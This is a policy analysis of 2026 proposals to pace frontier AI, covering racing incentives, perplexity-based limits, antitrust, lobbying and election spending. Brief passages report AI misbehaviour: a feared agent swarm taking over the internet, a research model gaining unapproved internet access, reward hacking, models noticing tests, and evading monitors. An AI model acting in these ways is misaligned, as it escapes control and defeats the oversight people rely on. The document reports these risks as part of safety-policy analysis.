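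Wage insurance does worse, mainly because Anthropic has not specified what it would pay. Giving a million people $10,000 a year would cost $10 billion annually, almost 29 times Anthropic's one-off $350 million. Anthropic should not have to pay all of that, since its competitors and the employers that replace workers also profit. A 2% levy on $500 billion of AI industry revenue would raise the full amount.

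Anthropic could make its promise of a "fair share" much more convincing by naming a rate and the level of unemployment at which that rate should take effect. If wage insurance is worth having, Congress can create it and tax AI companies to help pay for it, without waiting for them to make an offer.

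## Developers' requests for limits on the pace of AI development

Stockpiles and sturdier water systems take years to build, and AI may advance too quickly for them to be ready in time. Some developers now also ask for pacing, meaning limits on how fast AI capabilities advance, tied to evidence that safeguards are adequate.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak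 to teach researchers much about how powerful systems go wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

In June, Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier than a pause by many, but argued that it would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Whether that justifies continuing depends on what each company wants.

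Suppose companies A and B each choose to be cautious or to race. The points measure how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 7 |
| A races | A 7, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

Both companies like joint caution best. But if A thinks B is equally likely to race or be cautious, caution gives A an average of 5 points and racing gives 5.5, so A races. If B reasons in the same way, each ends up with 4 points when both could have had 10. A will choose caution only if it thinks the chance of B doing so is above 4/7, or about 57%.

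Now suppose both companies accept a common rule, and evaluators inside each company report any breach. If this makes A 90% sure that B will be cautious, A can expect 9 points from caution and only 6.7 from racing. Nobody has to threaten a fine, because each company already wants to be cautious if it knows the other will be too.

If a company that races alone gets 12 points instead, perhaps because its lead would win most of the market, racing earns A more points whatever B does. A would then race even if certain that B would be cautious. To make caution the better choice in every case, a penalty must exceed 4 points, or 8 if inspectors catch only half of the breaches.

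Even these companies might keep a voluntary agreement if they face the choice repeatedly. A company that cheats gets 12 points in the first round, but only 4 in the next if its rival notices and starts racing. Its total is then 16, against 20 for staying cautious. The agreement breaks down if cheating goes unnoticed, if the companies expect the agreement to end soon, or if one round's lead is decisive, as it might be with recursive self-improvement.

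Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's call within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). These endorsements are weak evidence of sincere support, because a company that secretly prefers to race also gains by persuading its rivals to be cautious.

Real companies can also choose how much to slow down. A company that is six months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still lead, so the argument against pausing alone is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one.

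### The two plans of November 30

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

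The most concrete of the new ideas is a mandatory waiting period. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay from Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

Such a wait would slow developers only a little today, but much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build a successor with its old model's help, and 120 days with its new model's help. If it has to use the old model for the first 75 days, it does about 42% of the work in that time and finishes the rest with the new model in 70 days, for a total of 145 days instead of 120. But if the developer could do the whole job in 18 days with the new model, the same wait would make it take more than 85.

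OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

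Amodei's waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if nobody has learned anything by then. OpenAI's limits could hold a developer back for years, but the essay names nobody to judge the developer's evidence or to stop a company that goes ahead without evidence. Developers may not need an enforcer if they prefer joint caution and can check on one another, but if some would rather race, a law with penalties is much more likely to restrain them.

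### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's plan needs a measure of how capable a model is. The company's chief scientist proposed using perplexity on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

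Suppose a model gives the four tokens that actually come next probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The product of these is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of the perplexity, also called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

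GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on this logarithmic scale and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a model in the 0.68 to 0.7 range would give it about 50%. The test text came from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

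Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that he did not set a first limit or a date.

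Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also captures efficiency gains, which a count of training compute misses. Those gains already matter for the law. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That would put most of them below California's threshold for a frontier model.

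Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built on pretraining might lose their basis as companies found other ways to improve their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The warning also applies to perplexity, which measures only this stage.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own. But he objects that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and actions, can make the model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 reproduces his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's chosen index of overall ability.

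| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could make matters worse, because a model trained with badly designed rewards may learn to maximise the reward without doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where lower scores are better, models with more pretraining did better, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these results are harder to trust because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

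Scores are also hard to compare across companies because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring the loss per byte of text instead. Microsoft could publish a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set.

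*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with better perplexity does not always make more correct predictions. Suppose two models each choose between two words, four times. The first gives the right word a probability of 51% every time, so its top choice is always correct, and its perplexity is 1.96. The second gives the right word 90% three times and 40% once, so its top choice is wrong once. Its perplexity is still better, at 1.36 (lower is better), because it gave the right word a much higher probability the other three times.

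Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including that written reasoning affects a model's ability, and never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would use tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The two positions are compatible. A limit at a log-perplexity of 0.88 or an index score of 145, whichever a model reached first, would have applied to both GPT-4.5 and o3.

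### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model after the Hugging Face break-in.

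Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first strengthen its alignment work and the security of its weights. It is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. For the developer that needed 120 days to build a successor, a 14-day wait would add less than five days.

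Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on October 26, so part of the November announcement had already been disclosed. The prospectus gives Anthropic's case some support, because misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risk. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

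Neither company gave up much time. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is better evidence that it will accept a substantial loss, since Amodei says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks separate what a company will do alone from what it will do only if others do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic divided its framework into precautions it would take regardless of its rivals and stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic likewise committed to embedded evaluators immediately but left common limits to an agreement among companies, with government support where the law requires it.

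Conditions can also let a developer weaken its commitments. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. This lets OpenAI relax precautions that a careless competitor has made pointless and expensive. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead the whole industry to lower its safeguards.

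A company that prefers joint caution can reasonably promise to slow down if its rivals do, but they may never do so. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it depended on every rival joining.

When a company promises to slow down if its rivals do, the wording makes a large difference. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of joining, all five will join only 33% of the time, but at least four will join 74% of the time. A company that means to keep its promise should therefore name the rivals that matter, say what evidence would satisfy it, and set a date for slowing down once it has that evidence.

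### Competition with China

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer.

Amodei agrees that China must not overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would protect the American lead with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger security against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This is a reasonable answer for a short delay. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, but a one-year delay would exceed it. If American models improved more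 slowly, Chinese developers that learn from them would also have less to copy.

But Amodei also wants China's cooperation, and protecting the lead makes that harder to get. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". A government has little reason to sign an agreement meant to keep it behind. It may be easier to start with measures that don't affect the lead, such as Britain's proposed compact on human control of AI or the AI incident hotline that the White House has taken steps to set up with China.

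### Antitrust law

American law may forbid AI developers from agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as one of these. A statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

In September, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division sued the companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that development needs to slow for safety, but object to private companies arranging it among themselves.

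Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern.

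Developers can do much safety work together without an exemption from antitrust law. In a 2014 statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers could probably share the signs of a misbehaving model on similar terms. The statement does not settle whether they may agree on when to train or release a new model.

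Specialists disagree about such agreements. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their case by asking for a slowdown, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect.

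Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The case suggests that an agreement between developers should set a minimum for what each will do for safety, never a maximum.

Each developer could also adopt a published limit independently, although a court might still infer an agreement from their discussions. A law would be safer for them. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for one, and a company that slows down to comply with it does not need an agreement with its rivals. This is a strong argument for Amodei's plan, but passing a law takes time, and Altman has said that developers can start work without waiting for a law or an exemption.

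### Checking the measures, and acting in the meantime

Outsiders cannot yet check most of what developers say about their pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These would be useful if evaluators could compare them with internal records. An evaluator with access to the logs could also confirm when a training run began and which models the research teams used during a 14-day wait. Judging whether an experiment was exempt safety work would be harder, because an experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

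In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about. A company that calls for everyone to slow down can look responsible without slowing down itself. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warned investors that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

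A company can ask for a common rule without first stopping work, just as people can campaign for a higher tax without paying extra in the meantime. But a rival's recklessness is a weaker excuse for continuing than developers sometimes imply. Suppose two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If one stops and the other carries on, the total risk falls from about 2% to 1%. Stopping would fail to reduce the risk only if it made the rival about twice as dangerous, perhaps because the rival took the first company's customers and rushed to serve them. A developer that cites its rivals as a reason to continue should publish its estimate of this effect, and should in any case take precautions that barely affect its competitive position, such as protecting its model weights.

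## How developers take part in writing the rules

A developer that asks for a common rule often has its own draft ready. OpenAI published its June 2026 blueprint the same week Altman met congressional leaders, and Anthropic's proposal followed eight days later. Officials need this help because few of them know what a test can measure or what a safeguard costs, but a few words in a definition can be worth billions of dollars to a company.

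### From an idea to a binding text

Officials or legislators draft a rule, somebody votes on it or signs it, and technical staff then turn phrases such as "severe risk" into tests. Developers can take part at each stage, and in the elections that choose the legislators.

| Stage | How developers take part | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Published blueprints; private briefings | The blueprints; for briefings, the broad subjects and the offices that lobbyists contacted |
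| Drafting | Comments on draft text | Formal comments on agency regulations; usually nothing for an executive order |
| Legislation | Testimony, letters, suggested amendments | Hearings and amendments, but not every letter |
| Technical standards | Test methods, expert committees, staff who join the government | Varies by agency |
| Elections | Super PACs and issue advertising | Spending and most large donors, but not the donors to some nonprofits |

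Federal lobbying reports reveal little about what a company wanted. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI's report for July to September listed cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models. This does not show whether OpenAI asked for stricter or looser evaluations.

Hearings reveal more, because legislators can ask follow-up questions in public. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could compel the executives to appear. Technical standards attract much less attention than hearings, but a small choice in a standard can decide which companies a law affects.

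### How capture works

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, and an official who depends on a company's knowledge may not notice it.

For example, OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners to decide how to measure recursive self-improvement. Developers would also supply measurements of their own progress. Khan points out that CAISI would formally write the methods, but the industry would shape much of their substance.

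Regulatory capture could happen even if everyone acted in good faith. CAISI would need to know what the newest models can do, and the companies hold the best records. Developers would naturally suggest metrics they already use and can calculate easily. Problems that already had a metric would then look solvable, and officials might put off the others. Legislators would write the law around the existing metrics because they had no alternative.

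Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once AI does "a substantial share" of AI research. At one company, researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% deciding what to try. A new model makes the coding six times as fast, so work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 (10 for coding and 40 for deciding what to try), and research goes twice as fast. Whether the law applies to the company depends on which of two defensible measures CAISI chooses. The company probably needs the safeguards if CAISI measures the speed of research, but it may score zero if CAISI counts the projects that AI completes without human help.

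For this reason Khan thinks the measurements are a more lasting source of influence than the statute. A respected public body that relied on the industry's standards would make the companies' preferences look like the government's judgement. Khan would prefer a more modest body without that authority.

A rule that a company wanted may also be good, so getting it does not necessarily mean the company has achieved regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on preventing capture, ask for evidence that a rule departs from the public interest and that the industry's efforts caused the departure. Few accusations of capture in AI policy, whether against Anthropic or its opponents, include evidence of both.

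The most direct research on capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen described advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried mainly about regulation that was absent, weak or too focused on some goals. The interviews help identify channels of influence, but they cannot show how often each one changes a rule, and they predate most of the spending described below.

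### What companies spend on lobbying

According to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026), the biggest technology and AI companies spent $109 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the first time the total had passed $100 million. The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures for Meta and Google below combine first-quarter amounts from the advocacy group Tech Oversight with second-quarter amounts from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

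| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | More than $26 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | More than $13 million | $7.7 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI are quickly increasing their lobbying spending from a low base, but Meta still spends far more than either. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Infobae reports quarterly records of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, although *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

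A company's lobbying total covers every subject it lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety and privacy, so much of its spending may have little to do with frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* searched lobbying firms' reports for words such as "chatbot" and found that the firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure could be too high because it includes the full amount from reports that also covered other subjects, or too low because it leaves out lobbying that companies reported themselves.

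The companies are buying a lot of access to government. According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than one for every two members of Congress.

In the European Union, the technology industry spends at least €151 million a year on lobbying and employs the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament, according to two campaign groups cited in taz's *Stark steigende Lobbyausgaben*. Companies report their spending in bands, and the groups generally used the bottom of each band. The total covers the whole technology industry, not only AI developers.

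Spending doesn't show how much influence a company has. For a book published in 2009, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Most attempts to change policy failed, regardless of who funded them. This tendency helps companies that prefer the current lack of a federal law, since they only need to prevent a change. But the study did not concern AI and predates super PACs.

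### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation to replace state AI laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, by its own count. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PACs and promised "tens of millions" to one of them.

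Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour more oversight. Anthropic appears to have given more later. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That would be $40 million, about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

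NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

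Leading the Future's 85% success rate doesn't show how much its support helped, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance, 42 would be expected to win without it. Public First's 59% is no easier to interpret, because it may have chosen harder races.

Bores's defeat in June was Leading the Future's clearest success, and it may have made other legislators more cautious about writing AI laws. But it was also expensive, because Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The group later spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds run for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI regulation that its funders opposed.

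Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's. Both may now vote on federal rules for Anthropic, Public First's largest known funder, and its competitors. The money helped people whose views suited Anthropic reach Congress, though it probably didn't change those views, since both men already favoured regulation.

Voters' views may have mattered more than either group's money. Two-thirds said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But a pro-industry group can still use its access to stop a bill, because most federal legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

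### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's two California bills show how companies can influence a law while publicly criticizing it. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

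In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, objecting to a proposed state agency for frontier models and to penalties before any harm had occurred. In August legislators removed the agency and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without giving it full support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

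Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and a final report in June. The final report favoured transparency, outside verification and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to match much of that advice. It replaced the general duty to prevent harm with a requirement that developers publish and follow safety frameworks. Legislators removed a plan for outside audits starting in 2030 shortly before the final vote.

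Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a federal testing agreement. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, though both welcomed the law in measured terms after Newsom signed it. Two trade groups that Google supports, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, also opposed the bill.

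Companies clearly helped to make SB 53 weaker than SB 1047. It is less clear that the public lost as a result, because Newsom might have vetoed another strict bill. New York and Illinois then followed much of SB 53, and Illinois added the audit that California had dropped, so California's weaker law didn't prevent a stronger one.

The developers' positions also changed. In 2024 Anthropic opposed penalizing developers before harm occurred, but by June 2026 it was proposing that an agency be able to block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In its blueprint, OpenAI treats the three state laws as the foundation for federal legislation but also wants that legislation to displace them. An official who followed either company's 2024 advice would have had to reverse course within two years.

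### The order that changed in twelve days

Companies had much less time to influence President Trump's order on testing, but some did so very effectively. Officials wrote the draft over several weeks with substantial industry advice, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted a shorter review than the 90 days it allowed, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

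Three officials briefed David Sacks, who had left his formal White House post. Sacks indicated that he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review. Late on May 20 he began raising objections, and he called Trump the next morning without telling even his own staff. Musk and Zuckerberg also contacted the president. Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way. He explained that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

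The callers had three main objections, and officials disputed at least two of them:

- Companies would feel forced to take part in a voluntary system. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, but that did not answer a worry about informal pressure.
- Reviews would slow down small updates. Officials replied that the draft covered only new frontier models.
- A later president could turn the system into a weapon. Officials replied that a later president would not be bound by the order anyway.

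The first objection was a good one, given the pressure officials put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. But a weaker order could not have prevented that pressure, because officials applied it through export law and an informal request.

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. It cut the review to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight because the two versions were so similar. BGR has an interest in how the result is seen, since its clients include Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, but the small number of changes supports Cooksey's view.

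The shorter limit could still make testing less useful. If a test takes four weeks, 90 days allow three rounds, with developers fixing faults in between. A 30-day limit allows one round and leaves two days for fixes.

How the change came about is more worrying than its size. Companies and agencies had weeks to comment on the draft, but a few people with direct access to the president could stop it overnight. Supporters of the longer review had no chance to answer them publicly.

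### The task force's 120-day review

The White House task force is now preparing the next set of federal recommendations. It had formally adopted its charter by October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If its 120-day deadline runs from then, its report is due in mid-February 2027. The work could take longer or move to a government agency, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

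Under its charter, the task force must review the risks from AI and the current ways of reporting breaches and other incidents, and recommend how the federal government can respond better under the powers it already has. Officials told the Journal that the task force would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Even before anyone has given evidence, that limits what the task force is likely to recommend.

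The members include Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. One of the three vice chairs is Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The outside participants include Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is also meant to advise the task force. Sunil names Zuckerberg, Huang and Andreessen among its members, along with Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Sacks is a co-chair. The administration cancelled the council's meeting on November 6, and the Energy Department briefly listed a new date before retracting it.

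Andreessen can advise the task force through the council, has a former colleague among its vice chairs, and funds the super PAC that opposes state AI laws. None of this is improper in itself, but the outside advisers named in these reports include no one who represents consumers, workers or a small AI company. The task force should seek out representatives of these groups before it writes its recommendations.

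### Why competent rules need the companies

Keeping developers out of the rule-writing would cause different mistakes. If officials had discussed a draft of Lutnick's June letter with Anthropic's engineers, they would have learned before sending it that the company could not block foreign users without shutting off everyone. Developers also know which tests give unreliable results and which safeguards slow a model down.

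Khan accepts that some industry advice is unavoidable because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. The government could eventually hire its own experts, but most people with experience of frontier models have worked for a developer. If officials refused to hire them, CAISI would depend even more on what the companies told it.

Companies can also expose faults in one another's proposals, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's perplexity measure. CAISI might not have found those faults as quickly on its own. But this works only where developers disagree. They all have reasons to want low compliance costs and limited liability, so officials also need critics who do not share those interests.

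### Workable terms of engagement

Developers should publish what they send to officials, with a confidential annex for details such as unpatched software flaws. The Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it on many pending rules to file a summary of each conversation, usually within two business days. If a similar rule had covered calls about the May order, supporters of the 90-day review could have replied before Trump signed the new version.

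Publication also makes it easier to check whether a company argues for the same thing in public and in private. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately urged the EU not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. Those positions can be consistent, since a company can want regulation but oppose a particular rule, but readers need both texts to judge. A company should also say when it disagrees with a trade group that lobbies on its behalf.

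Political funding raises a similar problem. In its June blueprint, OpenAI praised New York's AI law as part of an emerging consensus. The same month, a group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped defeat the law's author. Brockman gave the money personally and may disagree with the company, but OpenAI should have said publicly whether the campaign reflected its policy. Developers and their senior executives should promptly disclose all large political gifts, including gifts to nonprofits that need not name their donors. A developer that made no such gifts would be easier to trust, though it would leave its opponents' advertising unanswered.

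People who move between companies and government need stricter rules. For one year, federal ethics rules generally keep new officials from working on matters in which a recent employer is a party. The rules usually do not cover work on a test method for all developers, because no single company is a party to it. CAISI could require new staff to sell their shares in developers and stay out of decisions about a former employer for two years. It could also require staff who have evaluated a company's models to wait a year before joining that company. Longer bans might drive away scarce experts, so the government may have to pay people while they wait.

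Small companies and critics need to see a draft while they can still change it. Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing on the government's unpublished testing framework, according to Nolan. By contrast, nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice. But an invitation is of limited use to a ten-person company that cannot spare anyone to read the drafts. The government could pay ten independent experts $200,000 a year each to do that work. The total of $2 million is less than Anthropic spent on lobbying in the third quarter.

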